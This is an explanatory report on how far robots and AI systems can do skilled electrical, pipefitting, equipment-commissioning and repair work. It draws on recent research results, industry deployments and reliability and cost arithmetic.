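In older buildings, nobody may know where the existing cables are. TU Dresden's *E-Assist* project is developing a wall-climbing robot to find and record them, a projector that shows the wiring plan on the wall, and a mobile robot that cuts the slots. The project runs until October 2028 and aims to produce working demonstrators, so contractors probably won't be able to buy the results for some years.

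### Why flexible cable is hard

A robot needs six numbers to describe where a rigid plug is, three for position and three for angle. A cable can bend anywhere along its length, so describing it takes more numbers. If software treats the cable as a chain of 20 short rigid links with a three-way hinge between neighbours, it needs six numbers for the first link and three for each of the 19 hinges, or 63 in all.

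The robot also has to predict how those numbers will change. A cable sags under its own weight, springs back when released and keeps some of the curl from its drum. If the robot twists one end, a loop may jump up half a metre away. Pushing a cable is harder than pulling it, because a pushed cable buckles. The gripper or a bracket often hides part of the cable, too. *UniStateDLO* (2025) is one of several attempts to track a cable's shape when part of it is hidden.

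In one of the best recent results, researchers at Nvidia and the University of California, San Diego taught a robot arm to press a cable into a series of U-shaped clips on a board (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *SILO*). They simulated the cable as a chain of rigid links, with springs at the joints to make it elastic. The springs' resting position gradually shifted towards the current bend, so the cable also held a curl. This model is crude, but it runs fast enough for reinforcement learning in thousands of simulations at once.

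On the real robot, two cameras find the cable and software fits a line of equally spaced points to it. The trained network receives only the four points nearest the gripper. A simulated copy of the robot first makes the movement the network outputs, and the real arm then follows the copy. This prevents collisions with the clips and hides small differences between the simulated and real motors, but it makes the arm stop and start.

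The robot got a nylon rope through one clip in 24 of 24 attempts, through two in 22 and through three in 18. The three-clip route took 87 seconds. An earlier system, trained on thousands of human demonstrations, managed three clips in 12 of 24 attempts and took about 200 seconds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Tao and colleagues gave their robot the exact position of every clip.

The robot did as well with an Ethernet cable and a charger cable as with the rope, but succeeded 14 times out of 24 with a thicker HDMI cable. Most failures happened when the cable had to turn sharply between clips. If the robot had the same 75% chance of success with each further set of three clips, it would get through twelve clips about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A long cable tray has far more than twelve fixing points, though an installer could lay them out in a straight line to avoid sharp turns.

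More independent measurements may follow. *ManipulationNet* (2026) describes a standard cable test with a 3D-printed board and four kinds of fixture. A server sends each team its cable route only when the test begins, so a team can't train a robot on one arrangement and report the result as general skill.

None of this work covers pulling cable through conduit, where the main difficulty is friction. Each bend presses the cable against the wall of the tube, and the required pull multiplies:

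pull after the bend = pull before the bend × e^(μθ)

μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the bend in radians. With a friction coefficient of 0.35, one right-angle bend multiplies the pull by 1.7, and four multiply it by 9. A cable that requires 20 pounds of pull before the first bend would require about 180 after the fourth. The US National Electrical Code therefore allows no more than the equivalent of four right-angle bends between the points where electricians can reach the cable.

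Electricians already use powered winches to supply the force for long pulls. A robot would have to do the rest of the crew's work, which is to tie the cables to the rope, grease them, feed them in without twisting them or scraping the insulation, and stop when the pull feels wrong. Large copper cables can weigh several pounds per foot, much more than anything on a laboratory board.

### Plugging in connectors

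Robots do better at plugging cables in. If a robot holds the rigid shell of a plug, it can mostly ignore the cable behind it. Rivière and Denain cite an experiment in which a robot inserted four types of rigid plug (a USB stick, HDMI, DisplayPort and USB-C) with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each.

Other methods have produced less consistent results. The robot in *Touch2Insert* (2026) felt the shape of the plug and socket with a soft fingertip sensor. It inserted a Lightning connector in 20 of 20 attempts and a USB-C connector, which fits more tightly, in 13 of 20. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), a robot that learned from about an hour of demonstrations averaged a 92.8% success rate across five connectors. According to the paper, industrial automation requires 100%, and the robot would need new demonstrations for every new connector.

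A test in November 2026 used no demonstrations. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra in control of a robot arm and gave it written instructions for inserting a plug. The model uses camera images and force readings to judge whether the plug is touching the right thing, commands a small movement, and then checks again.

The model takes seconds to make each decision, but contact can change within tens of milliseconds, so the model can't prevent damage by itself. A simpler controller divides each movement into tiny steps and cancels any step that would push harder in a direction where the force is already too high. It also makes the arm give slightly, like a spring.

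With this arrangement, the arm fully inserted 15 types of connector in 136 of 150 attempts. It succeeded every time with the five easiest types, but only seven times in ten with Micro USB and Mini DisplayPort. An average insertion took over six minutes, about 90% of which was spent thinking and observing. The time for one type of power plug fell to 96 seconds with faster service from OpenAI and the memory of earlier attempts in the same conversation.

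The researchers also removed parts of the system in simulation to see which ones mattered. The full version inserted a tight-fitting peg in eight of ten attempts. It never succeeded without the written instructions or without the springy, force-limited control. When the model no longer received the force readings, the robot still succeeded seven times, but only by using a hard final push that the instructions allowed. This gives some support to Rodney Brooks's argument about touch, because the robot needed a controller that responded to force even though the model could manage without the force readings.

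Robot foundation models did much worse in the same simulations. After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of each task, the best of them inserted the peg in two of ten attempts. Surprisingly, a model with no robot training did better at a delicate physical task than models built for robots. But the researchers tested only a few tasks, and they designed the winning system themselves.

They also tested the arm on a real PC, with different lighting, a different background and new socket positions, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. But the three connectors were for power, earphones and USB, whose sockets are normally on the outside of the case. No robot had tried to wire the inside of a PC case when Rivière and Denain wrote in February 2026. The cables there have to go through narrow gaps, and the sockets are hard to see.

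The robot in Shan and colleagues' test also had an easier start than an electrician would, because the plug was already in its gripper and the socket was in view. A robot that must first pick up the plug can fail in more ways. In *OV-PEAR* (2026), the method for inserting a USB plug always worked if the plug began within 3 millimetres and 1 degree of the right position. The robot usually found and grasped the plug, but the plug sometimes shifted in its grip, and the insertion then failed even though the cameras had measured everything correctly.

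Retrying can make up for a lot of this. A robot that succeeds 92.8% of the time would reach 99.5% with a second attempt and 99.96% with a third, if the attempts were independent. *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion* (2025) describes a system that works roughly this way with the thin ribbon cables inside electronics. It combines touch-sensor readings from several attempts, and reached 100% success after a few. But retrying helps only if the robot notices that it has failed and hasn't bent a pin. A plug that slips for the same reason every time will keep failing.

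The most advanced use is on a production line in Luoyang run by the Chinese battery maker CATL. Humanoid robots called Xiao Mo plug high-voltage test leads into finished battery packs there, according to Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*. The leads are flexible, and the robots adjust to packs and sockets that are slightly out of place. CATL says the robots succeed more than 99% of the time and work almost as fast as a skilled worker, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL*.

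These are CATL's own figures, and CATL's founder is an investor in the company that developed the robot. Even so, a manufacturer that depends on the robots for its daily output has more at stake than a laboratory. The job is relatively forgiving, though, because the packs arrive one after another at the same station and a plug that doesn't go in holds up a test, whereas a bad connection inside a wall may go unnoticed until it overheats.

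CATL is still an exception. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, says that workers in electronics factories handle cables by hand today. It held a contest on cable handling in 2026, which attracted more than 5,000 participants, according to Intrinsic's *Unlocking the value of physical AI for manufacturing* (2026). The ten best teams ran their software on a real robot at Intrinsic's headquarters.

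Nearly all of these robots work with ready-made plugs, but much of the wiring in a building ends in bare wire. An electrician strips off the insulation without nicking the copper, keeps the strands together, pushes them into a terminal and tightens the screw to a specified torque. Unlike a plug, the wire has no rigid shell for a robot to hold. Connecting bare wire may be the hardest part of termination to automate, and the results with plugs are little evidence of whether robots can do it.

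### Splices and live lines

A machine can do much of the work of making a delicate joint when the parts are always the same, as with optical fibre. A technician strips, cleans and cuts two glass fibres and lays them in a fusion splicer. The splicer views the ends through a microscope, aligns them with small motors and melts them together with an electric arc. Telecoms crews have used these machines for decades, but the technician still has to find the right fibres beforehand and pack the finished joint into its case.

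To join two high-voltage power cables, a splicer has to cut the several layers of each cable back to different lengths, connect the conductors and rebuild the insulation around them. Splicers usually do this by hand, often in a trench or manhole. A scratch or trapped air bubble concentrates the electric field and can eventually destroy the joint.

On live overhead lines, the machines mostly hold wires. The contractor Great Southwestern Construction uses remotely controlled arms to lift energised wires and keep them clear of the crew, so the utility doesn't have to switch off the power. EC&M reports that the arms can carry between 300 and 5,000 pounds per wire and work on lines of up to 500,000 volts. The line workers control them from up to 100 feet above the ground.

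This is commercial teleoperation, and it makes the work much safer and much easier on workers' backs. But people still do the fine work on the pole, and the arms rely on an operator who understands the job. Tri-City Electric, a contractor in Iowa, also uses remote-controlled cutters for safety. When its electricians remove one cable from a bundle, they occasionally pick a live one by mistake. The cutter doesn't make this mistake less likely, but it protects them by letting them stand well back.

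### Welding and fitting pipe

Pipe welding is the most automated skilled step in either trade. In a workshop, a motor can turn the pipe while the welding torch stays still, so the molten metal stays in the best position. Some machines also use a camera to keep the torch on the seam.

In the building, the pipe can't turn, so crews use orbital welders. The welding head clamps over the two tube ends, and the arc from its tungsten electrode melts them together. Thin tube usually needs no added metal. Argon flows inside and outside the tube to keep air away from the hot steel. The tube gets hotter as the weld goes on, so the program lowers the current in stages to keep the arc from burning through the wall.

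Orbital welders make more consistent welds than most people could by hand, which is why builders use them for the gas lines in chip plants. But an orbital welder follows a preset program, so it welds the tube ends even if they don't meet squarely. A common wall thickness for this tube is 1.65 millimetres, so an offset of half a millimetre leaves almost a third of the wall unmatched. The operator prepares the ends, sets the gas flow, clamps the welding head in place and makes test welds to check the settings.

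Lining up the ends of two pipes, which fitters call fit-up, is difficult because the pipes are long. If a fitter joins a six-metre pipe one degree out of line, the far end will be about 10 centimetres out of place and may miss its bracket. She has to watch both ends of the pipe at once, shift the hangers and sometimes pull the pipe into line with clamps. The last piece in a run is harder still because it has to fit between two fixed ends, so she measures the gap on site and cuts the piece to match.

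A robot could in principle measure that gap more accurately than a person with a tape measure. Fitting the pipe in the measured position is harder, because other crews have already half filled the space near the ceiling. Making more of the joints in a workshop avoids some of this difficulty, but the sections still have to fit together in the building.

Testing and cleaning require less dexterity but a lot of walking, connecting and checking. Under ASME B31.3, the American standard for process piping, a water test normally takes the line to at least one and a half times its design pressure. Before the test, a fitter has to close the right valves, cap the open ends and disconnect anything the pressure might damage. If the pressure drops during the test, the fitter looks for the leak. High-purity gas lines also need purging with clean gas and helium testing for tiny leaks. EC&M mentions robots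 that inspect the inside of live gas mains, but many of the tubes in a chip plant are too narrow for a robot to crawl through.

### Clashes and signatures

Robots that work from a digital model depend on its accuracy. If a designer puts a row of racks in the wrong place, a drilling robot will follow the model accurately and drill thousands of holes in the wrong place. Software can check the model for clashes, such as a pipe that runs through a duct, but that check won't catch a duct that a crew hung two inches lower than the drawing shows.

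Scanning robots can help here by comparing the finished work with the plan every night. Someone then has to decide what to do about the differences. An electrician can run her conduit around the low duct, but that may add two bends and exceed the limit of four. She would then need another box where the crew can reach the cable, and that box has to stay accessible after the ceiling is closed. Or she could ask the sheet metal workers to raise the duct, which someone would have to pay for. A general-purpose AI model might already be good at suggesting options, since most of the problem is geometry and written rules. But it would need an up-to-date picture of the ceiling and the authority to make another crew redo its work.

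The law also requires people to take some of the responsibility. In much of the United States, states or cities license electricians and electrical contractors, and a contractor needs a permit before starting. A licensed person does or supervises the work, and an inspector approves it before the power is turned on. British law requires anyone whose electrical work could be dangerous to have the necessary knowledge and experience, or to work under suitable supervision.

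These rules don't necessarily stop a robot from tightening a terminal. A licensed electrician is already responsible for work done by apprentices or with power tools, and could probably be responsible for a robot's work in the same way. But several US states limit how many apprentices each qualified electrician may supervise. If regulators treated robots like apprentices, the number of licensed electricians would also limit the number of robots doing electrical work.

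Welding is a more encouraging precedent. The American code for welding qualifications has separate tests for welders, who guide the torch by hand, and welding operators, who run machines. The code began accepting machine welds once there was a way to qualify the machine's settings and its operator. Wiring robots could be accepted in the same way, but their developers would first have to show that the robots make good connections in conditions that vary much more than those of welding two clamped tube ends.

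## Can robots commission and repair production equipment?

Robots do almost no commissioning of production machines. They do some maintenance, but mostly a few routine jobs on one model of machine, or work in places too dangerous or remote for people. Software has progressed further, because much of the job is finding out what is wrong, and modern machines record a lot of the evidence.

### Commissioning an etching machine

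An etcher is a chipmaking machine that uses electrically charged gas to cut patterns into silicon wafers inside a vacuum chamber. Most chipmaking machines arrive in tens of crates and take a specialist team from the manufacturer several weeks to install, according to Hamling in *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, a guide from the consultancy Deloitte. Parts can be late, damaged or missing, so the team has to check each delivery.

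Workers wipe everything down in a separate room before it enters the cleanroom. MIT.nano's *Equipment Move In and Wipe Down Proceedure* (2022) bans cardboard, paper and wood even from that room. Installers then put the machine in its marked position and turn its adjustable feet until it is level. The arm inside the machine passes wafers through narrow slots, so a slight tilt can make it scrape or drop them.

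The next step is to hook up the equipment. Before the power goes on, someone has to check the connections, voltages and grounding, test for short circuits, and make sure that workers can lock off every source of energy. NY Creates' *Equipment Commissioning Procedure* (2025) sets these requirements for chip research sites in New York State.

Even turning on the cooling water takes two people there. One stands at the machine while the other watches the building's water pressure and stays on the phone. The first technician opens the return valve a crack, spends two minutes listening or feeling for flowing water, and then opens the valve about halfway. Next, the technician opens the supply valve one-eighth of the way, waits another minute, and slowly opens it further. Opening the valves too fast could lower the water pressure for other machines.

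A motor and a pressure sensor could easily carry out this routine. But fitting a motor to every valve would be hard to justify, because a crew may open a particular valve only a few times in the machine's life.

The leak checks are strict. A technician pumps the air out of a line or chamber and sprays helium around the outside of each joint. A detector connected to the pump picks up any helium that gets in. NY Creates' *Specifications for Semiconductor Laboratory and Facility Equipment and Support Equipment* calls this inward flow an inboard leak. The checklist in Maryland NanoCenter's *Bringing FabLab Processing Tools and Processes on Line* (2005) sets a limit of about a billionth of a cubic centimetre per second, a rate at which one cubic centimetre of helium would take about 32 years to leak in.

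Before dangerous gases can flow, staff test the gas detectors, the exhaust and every interlock. Interlocks are safety devices, such as one that cuts off the gas when a door opens. NY Creates also requires a new test after any change to the machine or its operating system that could affect an interlock.

Technicians then calibrate the gas flows and temperatures and align the wafer-handling arm. In Maryland's procedure, the arm has to transfer 1,000 wafers as a test. Even with no failures, the test shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), with 95% confidence. Engineers adjust the etching process, run it at least 20 times on test wafers and count the stray particles.

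In the last step, acceptance, the customer checks that the machine meets the contract's requirements for performance, accuracy and throughput in conditions like those of a working fab (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). At NY Creates, staff must fix every listed defect before anyone can give final approval.

The table separates the handwork from the judgement at each step.

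| Step | Handwork | Judgement | What software or remote experts already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move-in and levelling | Uncrate, wipe, lift, position, adjust the feet | Which parts are missing or damaged | Track crates and parts |
| Hook-up | Connect lines, test circuits, open valves | Whether each connection is safe to use | Monitor pressure across the building |
| Leak checks | Spray helium, tighten or remake joints | Which joint is leaking | Measure the leak |
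| Calibration | Align arms, attach reference instruments | Whether the part or its sensor is wrong | Run routines, apply some corrections |
| Test runs | Load test wafers, clean the chamber | Why a result is outside its limits | Run the process, analyse the results |
| Acceptance | Very little, unless a test fails | Whether the machine meets the contract | Collect and compare results |

SEMI's *Guide for Tool Accommodation Process* sets out a generic sequence of steps from procurement to acceptance. The order hardly varies, but the physical work within each step does. The early steps are mostly handwork. Once the machine is running, it can do much of its own testing, but if something fails, a technician has to open it up.

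Some machines take far longer than several weeks to install. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reports that 250 engineers from ASML and Intel needed about six months to install a $380 million scanner in Oregon. That would be 125 person-years if they all worked on it full time, though many were probably there for only part of the job. Intel says the machine came in more than 250 crates, inside 43 freight containers. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML saved time by shipping modules it had already tested directly to Oregon.

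Replacing installers with robots wouldn't make a fab much cheaper. Hamling puts the cost of installing most machines at hundreds of thousands of dollars each. If a fab has 500 machines and each costs $300,000 to install, the total is $150 million, or about 3% of the $5 billion to $6 billion that Hamling's figures imply for the equipment. Robots could help mainly by getting the machines working sooner, since a fab can't reach full output until they do.

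### Repairing the same machine

Suppose six months later the etcher starts cutting unevenly. Its software reports that the chamber pressure is slightly too high. The cause could be an air leak, moisture coming off the chamber walls or a faulty gauge.

One way to tell whether a vacuum chamber has a leak, moisture or a faulty gauge is to close the valve to the pump and watch the pressure. A leak makes the pressure rise at a steady rate, while moisture makes it rise more and more slowly. If a second gauge shows no change, the first one is probably faulty. Software can run this test and interpret the curve, but it can't identify which of a dozen seals has failed, so someone has to go round the chamber with helium to find the leak.

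Replacing a cheap rubber seal can easily take a day. The technician first flushes out any toxic gas, locks off the power and gas lines, and lets air into the chamber. She removes the panels and anything else in the way, which may take longer than changing the ring itself. Then she undoes the bolts, lifts the lid, takes out the old ring, cleans its groove without scratching the metal, and fits a new one. She tightens the bolts a little at a time, moving back and forth across the lid so that it closes evenly, and realigns any parts she moved. Finally, she pumps out the air, repeats the leak check, and runs test wafers.

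Remote experts already do much of the diagnosis. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a support engineer in Arizona who handles problems that the first line of support has passed on. He starts his day by reading a report on customers' problems over the past 12 hours and what colleagues did about them. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says its support engineers also use AI to diagnose machines, which can make preventive maintenance more efficient. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when specialists couldn't travel, ASML used augmented-reality headsets to guide technicians at customers' fabs.

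Telecoms companies divide the work similarly. According to *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026), monitoring software raises alarms that help staff locate a fault in an optical network, and field technicians then repair the fibre or replace the faulty module.

AI could therefore relieve a shortage of skilled technicians before robots can do the repairs, because people who can follow careful instructions are much easier to find than people who have seen the same fault before. But diagnosis and handwork are hard to separate completely. Technicians often find a fault by swapping a part to see whether the problem goes away, or by feeling a pump for unusual vibration. An AI system would need a person or a robot to do these tests.

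### Why repairs vary more than assembly

A new machine is assembled from clean parts in a known condition, while a machine that needs repair has been through heat, vibration and corrosion, and perhaps several earlier repairs.

For example, the threads of stainless steel bolts can tear and weld together under pressure, which engineers call galling. A technician can often feel whether a stuck bolt is turning or only twisting, and stop before it snaps. She might then try heat or an impact wrench. Drilling the bolt out is a last resort, especially in a machine that has to stay free of metal particles.

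Such problems don't have to be common to cause trouble. If a job involves 20 bolts and each has a 2% chance of seizing, the chance that at least one seizes is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

A robot that could handle only normal bolts would then need help with a third of its jobs, even if it never made a mistake.

Other damage stays hidden until the technician has taken the machine apart. She may remove an old seal and find a scratch across the metal underneath that would make a new seal leak too. Parts may also be missing. A previous technician may have replaced a lost screw with a longer one, or the manufacturer may have stopped making the part. People usually improvise in these cases, which requires understanding what the part is for.

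Rare faults are hard to diagnose and hard to train robots on. Suppose a fault occurs once every ten years on each machine. A fab with 20 of these machines will see it about twice a year, while a manufacturer with 1,000 in use will see it about 100 times a year. The manufacturer is therefore better placed to collect training data than any one fab. But according to Hamling, some of ASML's scanners have more than 100,000 components, so there must be many possible faults that even ASML has hardly ever seen.

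A lot of maintenance is much more regular than this. Technicians clean chambers and replace worn parts on a schedule, whether or not anything has failed. Better prediction can also move some repairs into the schedule. Dam (2026) reports in *Can AI Run Its Own Data Centers?* that AI systems can spot some failures up to two weeks before traditional monitoring does, and that operators deal with over 85% of potential equipment failures during scheduled maintenance. Scheduling a repair makes it easier to have the right part and tool ready, but it doesn't stop the bolts from seizing.

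### Data centres

Data centres should be among the easier places for robots to do repairs. The floors are flat, the racks stand in straight rows, and technicians can slide out many failed parts and plug in new ones. Operators can also restart most servers over the network.

Wired reported in August 2026, based on interviews with current and former workers, that Meta was testing robots for maintenance in its data centres. According to TechRepublic's summary, *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been working on network cables at Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than human technicians, and people supervise them. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm for switching servers off and on.

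In New Albany, Ohio, Meta is testing ABB robots for reseating components, which means pulling a part out and pushing it back in to restore a bad connection. The robots have four wheels and a six-jointed arm, according to Techstrong IT. A much simpler device presses a Mac Mini's power button on remote command. Meta probably needs it because a Mac Mini lacks the remote-control hardware that most servers have.

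All of this is still at the trial stage. Meta uses other robots at multiple sites to carry heavy server racks and track inventory. TechRepublic reports that the inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and that their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers have to move some machines between buildings by hand.

Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told Wired that the field had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

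One worker fears that robots could take on 80% of the work in some roles if Meta gets them to swap cables successfully, according to TechRepublic. News stories about the tests often say that robots could do 80% of the work, but Techstrong IT points out that Meta made no such projection.

Other outlets broadened the claim as they repeated it. *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) applied it to the facilities' workload and attributed it to the Kinova arm. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* refers to 80% of "human workload". Meta, meanwhile, says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work.

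Other operators use robots mainly to watch over the buildings, which can reveal problems that someone still has to fix. According to Fortune (2026), Boston Dynamics reports high demand from AI companies for Spot, its four-legged robot, which patrols data centres.

### Lam Research's maintenance robot

Chipmakers already use a robot for a few scheduled jobs on etchers. The robot, Dextro, is an arm on a cart. Lam Research, which makes the etchers, introduced it in December 2024 and said that several advanced fabs had deployed it. *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) reports that an engineer or technician guides the cart to a machine, docks it and operates the arm remotely. Docking puts the arm in a known position relative to the chamber, which removes much of the variation that makes repairs hard.

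At its launch, Dextro did three jobs. It installed and compressed parts that wear out, more than twice as accurately as a person. It tightened the bolts that seal the vacuum, which Lam says people get wrong up to 5% of the time when they do it by hand. It also cleaned polymer off the chamber walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart. People who clean the walls by hand need heavy breathing equipment.

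Lam says a job takes up to 30 minutes, including docking and undocking, and typically two to four times as long by hand. One Dextro can look after up to 100 chambers if each needs a visit once a month. That gives a rough estimate of the time saved:

With Dextro: 100 × 0.5 hours = 50 hours a month

By hand: 100 × 1 to 2 hours = 100 to 200 hours a month

If someone has to stay with the robot throughout, it saves 50 to 150 hours of labour a month, or at most about one full-time job. The shorter downtime may be worth more to a chipmaker, since each chamber can return to production 30 to 90 minutes sooner. These figures come from Lam, the manufacturer, and cover only the jobs it chose to automate.

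Some evidence suggests that customers value the robot. In Lam Research's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive said that Dextro and Lam's monitoring software had recently helped the company win service contracts with multiple memory-chip makers. Payment under these contracts depends on performance, so Lam would presumably earn less if the robot didn't work.

But Lam also added about 1,900 employees in the quarter to September 2026, an increase of more than 8%. Most of them joined its factory and field teams, partly because it had more machines to install. This suggests that robots haven't removed the need for people who install and service machines, but demand was growing quickly, so Dextro may still have saved labour.

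### Nuclear plants and fusion reactors

Robots have routinely done some nuclear maintenance for many years. A steam generator in a nuclear power station contains thousands of narrow tubes, whose ends form a regular grid. Technicians attach a robot to the grid through an opening in the generator's wall. The robot moves from tube to tube and pushes a probe through each one to look for cracks. Similar machines can plug damaged tubes. Radiation makes this work dangerous for people, and the regular layout of the tubes makes it unusually orderly for maintenance work.

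Fusion researchers have done more varied work by teleoperation. At the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, operators controlled a two-armed machine called Mascot on the end of a long jointed boom. When Mascot's arms touched something, motors pushed back against the operators' hands so that the operators could feel the contact. In 1998, after experiments had made the reactor vessel too radioactive for people to enter, they used Mascot to replace components at the bottom of the vessel. They later used it to help install thousands of new wall tiles.

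The crew rehearsed on a full-size replica, and engineers had designed many of the parts, bolts and tools to suit Mascot. Even so, such work is slow. As a rule of thumb, a job takes several times as long through arms that transmit force as it does by hand, and it can take tens of times as long with simpler arms that an operator moves with switches. The example supports the argument that people can do skilled work by teleoperation, but the slow pace would be a problem in an ordinary factory.

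Remote handling is slower still where nobody planned for it. At the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, workers tried in August 2024 to retrieve a sample of melted fuel with a telescopic device, but stopped because they had put sections of pipe in the wrong order. They started again in September, and then the cameras failed. In November they retrieved less than a gram of the plant's roughly 880 tonnes of fuel debris.

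### The seabed and wind turbines

Oil and gas companies depend on teleoperated vehicles in water too deep for divers, who rarely work below about 300 metres. Pilots on a ship use the vehicles' arms to turn valves, plug in hydraulic lines and replace some modules. They can do so partly because the industry has standardised the handles and sockets on underwater equipment. A pilot can turn a valve by fitting a motorised tool into a matching socket, without gripping the valve as a person would.

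This approach covers only part of the work of repairing undersea communications cables. An underwater vehicle can find the damaged section, cut the cable and attach a line to it. The crew then pulls the ends up to the ship, where technicians do the delicate work of splicing the glass fibres and sealing the joint under cover.

Rain and grit gradually wear away the front edges of wind turbine blades. Companies such as Aerones and Rope Robotics sell repairs by robots held against the blade by ropes. Operators nearby use the robot to clean and sand the worn edge and spread a new coating over it. Without a robot, technicians usually do this while hanging from ropes themselves. Much of the repair consists of moving a tool along a smooth surface, like sanding drywall. People still replace the bearings inside the turbine, which is a very different job.

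### When slow repairs are worth paying for

Most of these robots work on equipment whose shape and position the operators know in advance. Many of the parts have fittings that make them easy to replace, and other jobs mostly involve following a surface. The slow robots do work that people either can't do at all or need expensive protection to do. Dextro's maker says it is faster than a person, but it does only a few jobs on particular models of etcher.

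Ordinary factory repairs have few of these advantages. A technician can walk to the machine in a few minutes, and the machine may produce nothing until it is fixed. The earlier estimate that a robot working at a quarter of human speed could still pay for itself quickly doesn't apply if an expensive machine is idle until the robot finishes.

A scanner like Intel's costs about $8,700 an hour if its owner spreads the $380 million price over five years of continuous use. If a technician could repair it in four hours and a robot in sixteen, using the robot would save $120 in wages at $30 an hour, but the twelve extra hours of idle time would cost about $104,000. For a $500,000 machine, the same delay would cost only about $140, close to the wages saved. Slow robots therefore make more sense for repairing cheap machines, or machines with a spare next to them, than for repairing the ones that limit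 a factory's output.

Robots might be useful sooner for work that doesn't stop production, such as cleaning spare parts or preparing tools. They could also stay inside a hazardous area, so a repair could start before a person has put on protective equipment. In those cases, even a slow robot could shorten the stoppage.

### Can robots repair robots?

Robots can do a few simple repairs on themselves or other robots, but they can't yet keep a fleet running without people. UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid can change its own battery, and many factory arms can change the tool on their wrist. Both tasks involve swapping parts that engineers designed to come off easily.

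The International Space Station provides a better example of an actual repair. In 2014, controllers on the ground used Dextre, a two-armed robot, to replace a faulty camera on Canadarm2, the larger arm that carries Dextre. But when one of Canadarm2's gripping hands wore out, astronauts replaced it on a spacewalk in 2017.

Robot arms on Earth might be a reasonable place to start. The arm in Dextro, a Universal Robots UR5e, is made of joint modules that a trained technician can replace. To do the same job, a second arm would have to support the first one's weight, undo small screws, unplug the cable inside, fit the new joint and reconnect everything. Software could then help with the recalibration. Laboratory robots have done some of these steps separately, but there is no known case of robots doing the whole job as part of a factory's normal maintenance.

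Diagnosis is easier because a robot already measures the current, temperature and position of its own motors. A joint that needs more current than usual for the same movement may have a worn gearbox. The robot's software can report this and order a replacement gearbox before the joint fails, but a technician usually has to install it.

Robots don't have to repair each other to save a lot of labour, as long as they don't break down too often. The number of technicians working at any moment is roughly:

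number of robots × hours per repair ÷ operating hours between breakdowns

If 1,000 robots each broke down every 500 hours and each repair took a technician five hours, repairs would keep ten technicians busy at any time. If the robots broke down every 50 hours, repairs would keep 100 busy. The higher breakdown rate is a real concern for robots with hands, because Rodney Brooks doubts that jointed fingers last long.

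## How reliable, fast and cheap must a robot be to replace a tradesperson?

Most jobs in the trades have many steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole job. If a robot succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the job with probability:

pⁿ

A technician replacing a pump might go through 50 steps, counting each bolt, valve and fitting. A robot with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish the job only 8% of the time. At 99% it would finish 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it would finish 95% of the time.

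As a rule of thumb, a robot that must finish 95% of its jobs can fail at about 5% ÷ n of the steps, where n is the number of steps in each job. That allows one failure in 1,000 steps for the pump and one in 10,000 for an electrical cabinet with 500 terminals. The best published success rates for robots handling objects are a little over 99%, on narrow and familiar tasks. Failures are often concentrated in certain jobs, so a robot that fails mainly on rusty pumps will complete more of the clean ones than this formula gives.

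A robot doesn't have to get every step right the first time. If it catches and fixes a share r of its failures, its success rate per step becomes:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. The table shows how often a robot would finish the 50-step job.

| Success rate per step | No recovery | Fixes 80% of failures | Fixes 98% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
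| 99% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A robot that gets one step in 20 wrong but fixes 98% of its mistakes completes as many steps correctly as one that gets one step in 1,000 wrong and fixes none. Retrying adds little time, because a robot with a 95% success rate that repeats each step until it succeeds needs an average of only 1.05 attempts per step.

### Errors that nobody notices

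A robot can't recover from mistakes it can't detect. For example, a loose electrical terminal often looks fine and works at first. Suppose a poor connection has a resistance of 0.05 ohms and carries 20 amps. It lowers the voltage by only 1 volt, so the equipment runs normally. But it gives off 20 watts of heat (20² × 0.05) in a spot the size of a screw, and could eventually start a fire.

How often a robot can make mistakes and still save money depends on what they cost to fix. In an example with invented but plausible prices, an electrician costs $30 an hour and takes two minutes per terminal, so a robot can save at most $1 on each one. A visible mistake that takes her five minutes to fix costs $2.50, so the robot could get one terminal in three wrong and still save money. If a hidden mistake costs $500 to trace and repair months later, one in every 500 terminals cancels the whole saving.

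One advantage of robots is that a powered screwdriver can record the torque on every terminal, while many people tighten by feel. But the torque can be correct even when the screw has clamped the wire's insulation instead of its copper. Tugging on each wire would catch some of these errors. If an electrician has to inspect every terminal, though, the robot may save her little time.

A robot could be far from perfect and still do some jobs better than a person. Lam Research says that technicians get the vacuum-sealing bolts on its etchers wrong up to 5% of the time.

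### How quickly would a slow robot pay for itself?

Binder's six-week payback for a $30,000 robot assumes that it replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock:

168 hours × $30 = $5,040 a week

$30,000 ÷ $5,040 = 6 weeks

That requires human speed, but Physical Intelligence's robot took four to ten times as long as a person on most of Holson's household tasks. A robot that worked at one fifth of human speed and ran 80% of the time would take 37 weeks to pay for itself:

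$5,040 × 0.2 × 0.8 = $806 a week

$30,000 ÷ $806 = 37 weeks

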